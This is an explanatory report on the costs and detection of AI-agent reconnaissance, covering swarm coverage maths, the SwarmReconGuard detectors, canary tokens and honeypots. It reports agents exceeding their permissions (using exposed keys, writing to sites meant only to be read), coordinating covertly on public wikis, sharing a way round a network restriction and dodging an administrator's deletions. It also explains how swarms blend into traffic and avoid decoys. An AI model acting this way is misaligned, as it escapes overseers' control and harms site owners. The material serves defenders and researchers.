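Developers charge for a model's work by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and not by the target, so checking the $2 figure requires estimating how many tokens a visit uses. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists prices for three models, from the small Luna to the flagship Sol. This estimate assumes that each step of a visit adds 2,000 tokens to the agent's record, of which the agent writes 500, and that the agent rereads the whole record before every step. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for stored text that a model rereads, and a quarter more than the normal input price for storing it.

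| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Estimated cost of 40 steps | Estimated cost of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.38 | $5.08 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $0.94 | $12.70 |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $1.88 | $25.40 |

So $2 is a reasonable estimate for a short probe by a strong model, but too low for a long one. The amount of text to reread grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a visit five times as long costs more than thirteen times as much. At $25.40 per visit and a 1 per cent chance of success, a find has to be worth $2,540 to cover the cost. The $500 estimate for human labour is also rough, but even at $100, a find would have to be worth $10,000.

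Two reports of actual use also suggest that agents can work at low cost, although neither concerns probing. LogRocket, a software company, had three Claude agents build a login system with tests and documentation for about $1.99. A customer quoted in an OpenAI guide for developers reported that Luna extracted data from documents with 98 per cent of an earlier model's accuracy, at one-eighteenth of the cost. The first report describes a single run, and the second is a testimonial that OpenAI chose to publish. Document extraction is still relevant because much of reconnaissance consists of reading documents and picking out the few facts that matter.

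The list price helps an attacker only if the provider doesn't block the work. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. An attacker who keeps losing accounts must pay for new ones, or run a freely downloadable model and pay for the hardware. Such safeguards probably do less against early reconnaissance, when the agent is only reading public pages.

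### Several agents at once

In the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explains that a group of agents works faster than one agent but less efficiently, because no single agent has all the context. A Chinese transcript, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*, includes his figures. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time one needs, at twice the cost to the user. Sixteen agents show a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency.

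If an attacker puts four agents on one target, the cost of probing it rises from $2 to $4 and the threshold rises from $200 to $400. The extra cost may be worth paying when speed matters, for instance to reach a vulnerable server before its owner installs a patch. Otherwise the attacker can give each agent its own target. The agents then don't need to coordinate, and the cost per target stays at $2 however many run.

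Extra agents on the same target also add little to the chance of success. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, OpenAI reports 90.4 per cent for Sol alone and 92.2 per cent for the four-agent setting. On SEC-Bench Pro, where a model must demonstrate flaws in complex software, the figures are 71.2 and 74.3 per cent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) likewise argues from the wider evidence that more agents mainly increase speed, with steeply diminishing returns on harder problems.

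Some multi-agent designs do worse than a single agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six of them with one agent that had the same tools. Five of the six were less accurate, by 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points, and cost more for what they achieved, though the study used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The Decoder describes experiments at Google in which a team of agents improved results by 80.9 per cent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate pieces. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each action changes what is possible next, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Surveying a thousand websites resembles the financial analysis, while working out how one unfamiliar system responds is closer to Minecraft, since each reply determines the next sensible request.

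The best case for teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). Agents shared notes in a common folder, and on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of $k$ agents solved as many puzzles as $4k$ agents working separately. But separate agents could do better when computing power was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. An attacker who spends $2 on a target has little computing power, and a website gives no clear measure of how close a visitor is to finding a weakness. An attacker with a valuable target and a large budget has more to gain from a team.

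### Limits on the saving

The simple condition leaves out what happens when a run fails, when the agent reports something that isn't there, and when somebody has to turn a genuine find into money. A fuller version is

$$p\,(v-u) > \frac{a}{s} + r\,h$$

Here $a$ is the cost of one run and $s$ is the share of runs that finish properly. The agent reports a find for a share $r$ of targets, and each report costs $h$ to check. Using a genuine find costs $u$.

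The earlier example can be extended with invented but not extravagant values. Half the runs fail, the agent reports something at one target in ten, checking a report costs $50 of a person's time, and using a find costs $1,000. The threshold then rises from $200 to $1,900. For a person who checks findings along the way, it would be about $51,000. The agent therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 27, which is far less than 250 but still enough to make a large number of additional organisations worth probing.

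Failed runs used to be a serious obstacle. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on deliberately vulnerable practice machines. The systems invented commands, repeated finished work and lost track of earlier results. In the reconnaissance tasks, people had to step in as many as seven times, though one system, PenHeal, needed no help. Most of the systems relied on GPT-4-generation models. Current models are much better but still fail often when the task goes beyond reconnaissance. OpenAI reports that Sol, given six hours per task, solved 33.7 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, though some of those tasks are impossible.

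Agents may well take over the checking too, which would bring $h$ down. The cost of using a find, $u$, is harder to reduce, and a find has to be worth more than $u$ however cheap the probe is. Herley considers this the neglected part of cybercrime. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs accomplices, known as money mules, who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form that no bank can take back. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business far more than the supply of passwords does. Herley was writing before ransomware became as widespread as it is today. Extortion requires no mule or buyer, since the victim pays, but somebody still has to negotiate.

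The value of a find will not stay constant either. If one attacker can probe a school for $2, so can others, and the tenth to find the same exposed password will get little for it. Herley argues that in the extreme case, where attacks cost nothing, attackers would exhaust every profitable opportunity as soon as it appeared.

Large networks are also technically harder to probe. Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, simulated an agent with ten minutes to find the open ports on networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines. When it examined one machine per turn, an agent with a strong model found every open port on the smallest network, 52.2 per cent on the middle one and 5.4 per cent on the largest. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 75.5 per cent to zero as the networks grew. Each turn took about eleven seconds,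 so the agent had time for only about fifty turns. The record of earlier results also grew too long for the small model's memory.

On the largest network, scanning one machine at a time would have been too slow even with a better model. When Örsdemir and colleagues replaced the model with an ideal planner, it still found only 508 of the 1,295 open ports before time ran out. They got better results by having the agent plan a scan for a whole batch of machines and an ordinary scanner run it. The strong model then found all the open ports there, and the small one found 91.6 per cent.

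Even with batches, decoys that appeared to have 780 open ports held up the scan for five minutes, half the time available, in as many as 20 of 20 trials on the smaller networks. Adding a model to vet the agent's plans reduced this to at most five trials.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The researchers measured the small model's behaviour on a test network of 30 nodes, but they assumed the strong model's speed and accuracy, and they tried the batch method only in simulation. They also gave every network the same ten minutes, whereas a real attacker could wait three hours or divide the machines among many agents. The poor scaling is mostly a reason not to have a model handle every machine individually. An attacker will do better to get the list of machines from a conventional scanner and use an agent only on the entries that look interesting.

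### Probing that nobody has priced

The reasoning above applies to people who want something from the target. Herley limits his argument to attackers with a financial motive and leaves open which targets are most at risk from anyone else. In task-driven probing, no attacker weighs the cost of an attack against what the target is worth. Whoever runs the agent compares the price of the tokens with the value of an answer, without considering what the website's owner could lose. During training, nobody makes even that comparison, because an answer earns only a score and the developer pays for thousands of attempts together.

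A low value of $v$ therefore does not protect an organisation. Agents sent attack payloads to the archive that holds Canadian divorce records of 1905 to 1911, on which no profit-seeking attacker would have spent $2. Such agents go to a site because it holds an obscure fact that someone has asked about, or has a page that looks as if it might. A site with awkward search forms and unexplained codes will get more requests from them than a well-organised one, because they need more attempts to find an answer there.

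The expense is also divided differently, since the person running the agent pays for tokens, while the site pays to answer the requests and for staff to work out what they were. If an analyst at the statistics office earns $60 an hour and spends an hour on the traces of a $2 visit, the office has spent thirty times as much as the visitor. Sites funded by advertising also lose income. In Sequoia Capital's *Parallel's Parag Agrawal*, the head of a company that builds web infrastructure for agents argues that the ad-supported internet collapses when agents visit instead of people. He has a product to sell, but agents have no use for advertisements.

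Task-driven probing does not depend on a site's value, so a cheaper model does not change which sites are valuable enough to probe. It lets people ask more questions and lets agents persist longer with each. Herley mentions small charges as a possible way to make mass attacks more expensive, and they would also shift some of the cost of task-driven probing back to the sender. At a tenth of a cent per request, someone who opens fifty pages would pay five cents. The 200,000-plus requests to the US Department of Education about school counsellors would have cost at least $200, which is very little for a company that trains large models but more than most people would pay for the answer.

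## How small findings add up, and whether defenders can notice

Agents working on the same question can save one another effort by sharing what they find. In May and June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's did this on other people's websites, where anyone could read what they wrote.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx et al., 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by these agents. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Reuters, which first reported the discovery, put the number of edits to DseWiki alone at more than 15,000. Another news report, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, says the agents signed their posts with 3,700 names over six weeks, though one agent may have used several. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the web, but some older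 sites also let them write.

The tasks gave the agents a strong reason to share answers. Each usually consisted of five timed questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then only 65 seconds for a later question. With so little time, an answer that another agent had already posted was very useful.

The agents' first posts, on 24 May, were lists of helpful links. On 16 June activity jumped, and agents began to write to one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. On 20 June one agent posted a way round a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. When the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The software developer Simon Willison lists how the agents found this wiki as an open question.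 They may have arrived there separately, because copies of the same model tend to make similar choices.

Other investigators soon found traces elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six individuals and groups. Their sources agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites, but one researcher counted 18 and Von Arx's group 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of those sites held only a few posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new ones to any company.

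*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of what the smaller sites contained. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki from May to July, posting useful links for one another. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, including some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

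Notes that agents write in public help a group only if other agents find and use them. Greig (2026) reports that agents probably run by OpenAI kept notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation. According to the foundation, this "did not appear to turn into coordination".

On the wikis, agents mostly exchanged answers to questions about public statistics. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled information about weaknesses. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their own message board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

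### What a group can learn

Two harmless answers can together reveal something that neither contains. Suppose one agent asks the imaginary statistics office for the total turnover of bakeries in a district, and another asks for the turnover of those with fewer than 50 employees. The answers are $3.1 million and $1.9 million. If the district has only one larger bakery, its turnover must be the difference, $1.2 million, which the office would not have published because it describes a single firm. Neither request looks suspicious, and neither agent learns the bakery's turnover unless they share their answers.

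Coverage, the share of the office's records that a group of clients has seen, measures how far such a group has got. If $R_i$ is the set of records that identity $i$ has seen and the office holds $N$ records, then

$$C = \frac{|R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n|}{N}$$

The union sign means that a record counts once, however many clients have seen it.

Let 10,000 identities make three requests each to the office's 20,000 records. If every request picks a record at random, some records come up several times and others never do. After $m$ requests, the expected coverage is

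$$C \approx 1 - e^{-m/N} = 1 - e^{-30{,}000/20{,}000} \approx 0.78$$

The group sees about 78 per cent of the database, although no identity makes more than three requests. No client would reach a limit of, say, 100 requests an hour. If no two members request the same record, the group needs only 20,000 requests to see the whole database.

| Coverage wanted | Random requests needed | Requests needed with perfect division |
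|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 13,900 | 10,000 |
| 78% | about 30,000 | 15,600 |
| 99% | about 92,100 | 19,800 |
| 100% | about 210,000 | 20,000 |

Dividing the work saves few requests at first, but many when the group wants the last few records. An attacker who needs one particular record and does not know its number has a 78 per cent chance of getting it with 30,000 random requests, but is certain to get it with 20,000 requests divided so that none are repeated.

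Coverage is the share of records that at least one client has seen, whether or not the clients pool their findings. Ten thousand unconnected users who each looked up three random records would also reach 78 per cent coverage, but each would have only three records. They would need to pool their findings to get a copy of most of the database.

Pooling also helps agents learn how a system is organised. Suppose the office gives its records six-digit numbers and uses only 20,000 of the million possible. Agents making 30,000 random guesses would find about 590 records, or 3 per cent of the total. If one agent works out that every valid number falls in four blocks of 10,000, and tells the others, half of all guesses within those blocks will succeed. The agents could then divide the same 30,000 requests without overlap and find 15,000 records, or 75 per cent, about 25 times as many as by guessing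 at random.

The attacker still has to obtain thousands of identities. Network addresses are fairly easy to get, and the agents on the German wiki used addresses from an anonymity network and from commercial clouds. Verified accounts are harder. If the office required one for each client, the attacker in this example would need 10,000.

### The limit on detection

The office's log records when each request arrived, which identity sent it, what it asked for and how the system replied. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tests how well a defender can detect a swarm from this information alone. The paper calls the threat *distributed collective reconnaissance*, in which a group of clients tries to learn as much as possible in total about a service, while each client behaves plausibly and stays within the limits for individuals, and the service keeps running acceptably.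 The defender cannot see the clients' instructions or messages and does not know which clients belong to the group.

This differs from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service to make it unavailable, and from a conventional scan, which a defender can often trace to one source. The definition describes an attack, but task-driven agents that divide up a large lookup could send exactly the same requests.

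A simple result from decision theory limits what any detector can do in this position. Let $P_B$ be the probability distribution of everything the defender might observe when traffic is benign, and $P_A$ the distribution when an attack is under way. If the two situations are equally common, the highest accuracy that any detector can reach is

$$Acc^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 + TV(P_A, P_B)\bigr)$$

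$TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if attacks and harmless traffic look exactly alike, and 1 if they never look alike.

Suppose the office records only whether anyone requested a certain technical page each morning. Someone does so on 30 per cent of harmless mornings and 50 per cent of mornings with an attack. The distance is then 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 60 per cent, which the office reaches by assuming an attack whenever someone has requested the page. A better algorithm would not help, because the office has no other information to use. If the page were equally popular on both kinds of morning, the office would do no better than tossing a coin.

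An attacker therefore wants to make the distance small, but doing so makes the swarm less efficient. Among the 30,000 random requests in the earlier example, nearly half would be for records that another client had already seen. Ordinary visitors repeat each other even more, because many want the same popular tables. A swarm that divides its work perfectly never repeats a request, and 20,000 requests in a row without a repetition would be extraordinary in normal traffic. To look ordinary, the swarm has to waste some requests on popular records or hide among enough real visitors that the repetitions come from them.

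### The SwarmReconGuard experiments

Tavakkoli and colleagues built a mock city-government data service, cut off from the internet, where clients could discover three harmless kinds of information: which ticket numbers existed, how many permits began with a given pair of characters, and technical information that the service revealed unnecessarily.

They then wrote scripts for 11 kinds of behaviour. Four were benign: ordinary use of popular pages, legitimate technical checks, broad but independent exploration, and bulk downloading. The last three make the test harder, since a detector cannot simply treat curiosity or high volume as hostile. The other seven were attacks. The researchers used two of these, independent random reconnaissance and a coordinated swarm that divides the work, to train the detectors. The remaining five appeared only in the test:

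- a coordinated swarm that avoids the technical information
- a swarm whose members each request roughly the same mix of things as ordinary clients
- a swarm that mixes requests for popular records with its exploration
- a swarm that waits between requests
- a group of attackers who make up 20 per cent of an otherwise harmless population

The researchers ran each behaviour ten times each with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 identities, for a total of 440 runs. Each identity made three requests, for a total of 3,666,300. They set the alarm thresholds using 299 separate runs of harmless traffic, aiming for false alarms in about 1 per cent of runs.

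The Gaussian method describes harmless traffic and the two training attacks by bell-shaped distributions of features such as how widely the requests range. It then calculates how much better the attack distribution fits the new traffic. A simpler method adds up such features with fixed weights. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, collects weak evidence over time:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \Lambda_t)$$

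Here $\Lambda_t$ is the evidence from the latest batch of requests, positive if the batch looks more like an attack and negative if it looks harmless. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset the evidence of a later attack. A hybrid version adds up a combination of three scores and subtracts a small fixed amount each time.

| Method | Known attacks detected (80 runs) | Unseen attacks detected (200 runs) | All attacks detected | False-positive rate (160 harmless runs) |
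|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Fixed weights | 93.75% | 7.5% | 32.1% | 0.625% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 36.1% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 0.625% |

The Gaussian method caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on, but only 6 of the 200 others. All 200 had the same goal as the training attacks, and an attacker could switch from one kind to another by changing a script. A vendor who tested this detector only on known kinds of attack could truthfully advertise a perfect detection rate.

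The unseen attacks were still distinguishable from harmless traffic. In a randomly chosen pair of one unseen attack and one harmless run, the Gaussian method scored the attack higher about 75 per cent of the time. The theoretical limit therefore does not explain the 3 per cent. Most unseen attacks scored somewhat higher than harmless traffic, but too low to cross a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms.

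Some methods caught larger swarms more easily. The hybrid CUSUM detected no attacks at 10 or 100 identities, 31.4 per cent at 1,000, and 85.7 per cent at 10,000. The largest size was tested with 70 attacks, 20 of them of known kinds, so the hybrid must have caught at least 40 of the 50 unseen ones. This is the most encouraging result in the study. A method that adds up weak evidence needs many batches of it, and ten identities making three requests each supply only about two, while 10,000 supply more than 450. Plain CUSUM did not improve steadily with swarm size. It caught 52.9 per cent of attacks at 100 identities, 34.3 per cent at 1,000 and 57.1 per cent at 10,000.

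The hybrid's alarms came late, however. Its median delay was almost 36 seconds, against about one second for plain CUSUM. At the largest size the service handled about 261 requests a second, so a swarm could make more than 9,000 requests during that delay. Late alarms and missed attacks both let the swarm learn more, so Tavakkoli and colleagues also measured coverage when the alarm came, or at the end of the run if there was no alarm. The methods differed little by this measure. Attackers averaged 4.89 per cent coverage with CUSUM and 6.15 per cent with the Gaussian method.

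The researchers also expected a map of which identities visited which parts of the service to expose coordination. But adding the map to a hybrid detector that lacked the cumulative sum reduced the share of attacks it caught from 28.9 per cent to 8.2 per cent. The idea may still be sound, since they tried only one hand-built set of measurements.

All these results come from scripts run against one artificial service, with no language-model agents. Real agents could be easier to catch. Those that searched the Education Department's site tried code numbers in order and made no evident effort to look like ordinary visitors. Agents could also be harder to catch, because one told to stay unnoticed can change its approach when the service starts refusing requests, whereas a script carries on as before. In the laboratory, the detectors also received the start and end of each run. A real office receives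 one continuous stream of requests and has to decide which to consider together.

### Why most alarms would be false

In the benchmark, CUSUM raised 103 alarms, and all but two (98.1 per cent) came from attacks. But attacks made up 280 of the 440 runs, or 64 per cent, a higher share than any ordinary website receives.

Suppose that one stream in 1,000 at the statistics office is hostile, where a stream is a stretch of traffic that the detector judges as a whole. With CUSUM's detection rate of 36.1 per cent and false-positive rate of 1.25 per cent, the probability that an alarm is right is

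$$\frac{0.361 \times 0.001}{0.361 \times 0.001 + 0.0125 \times 0.999} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3 per cent. Out of 100,000 streams, 100 are hostile and the detector finds 36 of them. It also flags about 1,250 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If an analyst earning $60 an hour spends an hour on each alarm, the office pays about $2,100 for every attack it finds, and still misses 64.

The 3 per cent figure is uncertain because the false-positive rate behind it is based on two false alarms in 160 harmless runs. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate extends from about 0.3 to 4.4 per cent, which would make between 1 and 10 per cent of alarms correct. The Gaussian method raised no false alarms on harmless traffic, but this is similarly weak evidence, since a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1 per cent would have a one-in-five chance of raising none in 160 runs.

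CUSUM would need a false-positive rate of about 0.036 per cent, or one harmless stream in 2,800, for half of its alarms to be right. Confirming that rate would take more than 8,000 harmless streams without a false alarm. The office could probably collect that many, but it would have to be sure that none of them contained swarm activity.

Even when an alarm is correct, the office learns only that this stretch of traffic contains a swarm, not which clients belong to it. In the test with a mixed population, four in five clients were harmless, so blocking everyone would mostly shut out ordinary visitors.

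The office can do better by checking each alarm against a second sign. Suppose this sign appears in half of all hostile streams and in one harmless stream in 100, independently of whatever set off the first alarm. When both appear, the probability of an attack rises from 3 to about 59 per cent. But requiring both means the office catches only 18 per cent of attacks. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on finding a second sign that really is 50 times as common in hostile traffic as in harmless traffic.

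### Timing and labels

An agent pauses while its model generates the next step, sends one or more requests, then pauses again while the model processes the results. OpenAI's agents produced these bursts and pauses, and Fetterman suggests that the same pattern may help defenders recognise criminals' agents. The pattern comes from the way agents work, so an attacker cannot remove it just by changing the instructions.

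An attacker can still disguise the timing of an agent's requests, for instance by holding them back and releasing them at irregular intervals. Spreading the work over many identities also weakens the signal, because a client that makes three requests leaves only two gaps to measure. The bigger difficulty is that harmless agents also pause to process between requests. Timing may help to tell an agent from a person or a simple script, but it does little to separate hostile agents from harmless ones.

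The names that agents choose for themselves can reveal more about what a group is doing. One page title on the German wiki combined the name of a public data site, Data USA, the subject of a question about cashiers with master's degrees, and a number. Fetterman notes that such labels can show how a swarm has divided its work. They also helped investigators find more sites. Within hours of the first report, an independent researcher in Germany had given the published posts to his own agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The agent found sites that the report had not mentioned.

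Those labels were on the message boards, however, so Data USA could not have found them in its own logs. A site that agents are searching usually receives only the requests. Its operators learn of the coordination if somebody finds the message board and tells them. DseWiki had received 20 edits in ten years when it began receiving thousands, and someone there soon noticed and started deleting them. But outsiders did not recognise the posts as the work of a swarm until late August, two months after most of the activity had stopped.

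Labels did sometimes appear in a site's own records. Many of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag pointing to OpenAI, and at Vanderbilt University agents wrote their queries for FBI crime data, along with somebody's access key, into a publicly visible log. But attackers who know that investigators look for such traces can tell their agents to leave none, or to leave traces that point to someone else. Fetterman points out that attackers also use their own servers to store and exchange results, so they don't leave some of the evidence that OpenAI's agents left on public sites.

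### Canary tokens

A canary token is unique text that a site's owner plants to find out who collected it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) used these tokens to trace how AI chatbots get information from websites. They set up 20 sites, each with ten blanks in its text, and filled the blanks differently for every automated visitor. One visitor might read that a fictional Alice came from New York, another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, its information had probably come through the second visitor. A single match could be luck, so the researchers relied on repeated matches.

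The method identified several collectors that the chatbots' makers had not disclosed. It worked even though many chatbots presented themselves to the sites as ordinary browsers, and some kept changing the browser they claimed to be. The site's owner can trace the text to the visit it came from without relying on what the visitor claims to be.

The statistics office could use the same idea against a swarm by adding invented entries to a list that no visitor has reason to consult. A swarm that reaches 78 per cent coverage has a 78 per cent chance of seeing any given entry, and is almost certain to see at least one of ten. The office could also word each entry differently for each client. If wordings given to fifty clients later turned up in one document, that would nearly prove that somebody had pooled what those clients collected, which request logs can only suggest.

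The proof depends on the text turning up where the office can find it. Seiden and colleagues could query the chatbots, but the office cannot query a criminal's private database. The text may also reach its user through intermediaries. Chatbots often repeated text that the researchers had shown only to search engines' collectors, and sometimes used stored copies of pages. A token may therefore identify a search engine that collected the page for unrelated reasons, but not the eventual user. A public body must also keep invented entries well away from its real statistics.

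A planted access key avoids some of these problems, because using it requires contacting a system that the owner watches. Nolan reports that agents collected access keys accidentally exposed online, then used them to get public figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. If one of those keys had been a decoy, its first use would have raised an alarm. Ordinary visitors have no reason to try a key that nobody gave them, so false alarms should be rare, as the base-rate calculation requires. Honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to attract intruders, rely on the same reasoning. But the alarm shows only that someone found the key and tried it, so it would not have distinguished the agents looking for crime statistics from a thief.

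### Harmless agents

As more harmless visitors use agents, a defender learns less from discovering that a client is an agent. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises figures from the security firm Human Security, which analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025 across about 1,200 customers. Traffic from AI systems nearly tripled over the year, while human traffic grew by about 3 per cent. Traffic from agents that carry out tasks in a browser grew nearly 80-fold.

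That growth started from almost nothing, and in December 2025 agents still accounted for only 1.7 per cent of AI traffic. Most of the rest came from programs that collect text for training models or fetch pages for immediate use. But a second year of 80-fold growth would make agent traffic larger than all AI traffic was at the end of 2025. The figures cover only Human Security's own customers, and more than 95 per cent of the AI traffic concerned shopping, media or travel. A statistics office or an archive may receive a very different mixture.

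According to the same summary, legitimate agents now browse products, create accounts and complete purchases, activities that used to be signs of a malicious bot. About 77 per cent of agents' interactions took place on product and search pages. A shopper's agent comparing prices there may request the same pages in the same order as a competitor's agent copying the catalogue.

Human Security also found that malicious scraping, the automated copying of data, rose by nearly 47 per cent in 2025. But the firm counted traffic as malicious if, among other things, it misrepresented its identity. Seiden and colleagues found that many ordinary chatbots do this by posing as browsers. Some of the increase may therefore come from chatbots answering users' questions, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to flag those chatbots.

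Harmless agents add harmless streams to the office's traffic, so a smaller share of streams is hostile and a smaller share of the detector's alarms is correct. They also make harmless traffic look more like reconnaissance, because an agent with a research question explores more widely than a person does and is less drawn to popular pages. This reduces the distance between $P_A$ and $P_B$ and so lowers the best accuracy any detector can reach. Thresholds the office set on last year's visitors will produce more false alarms, and if it raises them to compensate, it will miss more swarms. Tavakkoli and colleagues conclude that a service cannot rely on traffic analysis alone and must also either ask clients for more context, such as proof of what they are authorised to do, or disclose less to them.

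## What attackers have done with agent reconnaissance

Researchers can also count attackers' agents with honeypots, which are decoy systems. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, began running some for this purpose in late 2024. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe how they put deliberately weak servers at ten network addresses in various countries, gave them names that suggested government defence work, and listed them on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

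Almost everything that connects to such a server is a simple script, so Reworr and Volkov needed a way to pick out the agents. They hid notes in the text that the server displays. One note mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A script cannot act on this, but an agent or a curious person may, so they also timed the replies. Their own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type.

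The servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions in about three months, and only eight sessions appeared to come from an agent. In an earlier count, Palisade Research listed seven visitors who passed only the first test and one who passed both. At least one of the slow visitors, who often took more than ten seconds between commands, was probably human. Palisade concluded that mass hacking with agents was at a very early stage.

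The true number was probably higher, since an agent that ignored the notes would have been classed as a script. The servers also offered only remote login, whereas the best-documented campaigns of 2026 began at websites, print servers and firewalls.

Hidden notes work less well on newer models because developers train them to ignore instructions in the text they read. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that work without the agent obeying hidden instructions. To get something it wants, such as a set of passwords, the agent must first provide information that helps identify its model, such as a written explanation of the change it wants to make. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The researchers compared the text with samples from 15 known models, also used the model's name for itself if it gave one, and identified the right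 model about 90 per cent of the time. The writing still helped to identify the models when the researchers told agents to give a false name.

These were laboratory runs with models the researchers already had samples of. Attackers can also teach their agents to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent recognised common honeypots in 19 per cent of cases, and in 97 per cent once its instructions included a list of clues.

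### Scanning of AI servers

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. GreyNoise, a security company, runs a worldwide network of decoys, and the ones in this study imitated servers running Ollama, a program people use to host AI models on their own machines. The figure counts attacks on AI systems and does not show how many of the attackers used AI, so it is not evidence of growth from Palisade's eight.

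The sessions included two campaigns. In one, somebody tried to trick the decoys into contacting outside servers, with a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thinks this was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though it considers their conduct borderline. The other campaign began on 28 December and produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, or 88 per cent of the total, from two network addresses. Whoever ran it was looking for badly configured servers that would give strangers free use of commercial models. They sent a few harmless messages, such as a greeting or a question about the number of US states, to more than 73 model endpoints, apparently to see which model replied.

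A script with a fixed list of questions could have done all of this. Both addresses had a long record of attempts to exploit other known flaws, so GreyNoise considers the sender a professional who was compiling a list of targets.

Such a list could still help someone who runs agents. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on four attackers. Two of them ran their agents with very simple software and still broke into numerous organisations, and CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to a larger campaign is the budget for tokens. An attacker with stolen access to a model uses tokens that someone else pays for. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that one intruder active in Japan in August and September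 2026 tried to obtain model capacity cheaply by attacking AI services. But neither article connects a particular stolen server to a particular swarm.

The volume of scanning is also a poor guide to danger. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reports that in one week of March 2026, scans for Ollama servers rose by 38 per cent to 51,801 sessions, about one in 5,400 of the sessions GreyNoise recorded. Scans of industrial control systems rose by 513 per cent to more than 828,000, but most of them appeared to come from harmless internet-survey services. In the same week, GreyNoise saw its first scans for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which can contain access keys.

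### Firewalls and print servers

Among the 2026 campaigns with published counts, the one that reached the most machines depended on agents the least. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Many FortiGate firewalls also let staff connect to the office network remotely.

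The attacker scanned the internet for devices whose management login was exposed to the internet, then tried common passwords. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the devices. The attacker therefore chose victims opportunistically and used conventional software for the first round of reconnaissance. The attacker used commercial AI services to write many of the tools, including one that surveyed a victim's internal network after the break-in and ranked the machines worth attacking. The services also wrote plans with time estimates and expected chances of success. In one case the attacker gave a service a victim's complete network layout and asked how to get further into the network.

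A person carried out these plans, but not very well. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against patched software and closed ports, and AWS found that the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. The attacker still obtained the complete password databases of several organisations.

In a campaign on 31 August, another attacker gave agents much more of the work. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) reconstructs the campaign, which targeted PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printers. The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, used AI to develop and test attacks on a private copy of the software. Meanwhile, the attacker compiled a list of PaperCut servers from a service that continually scans the internet. Hundreds of agents then went through the list. They ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

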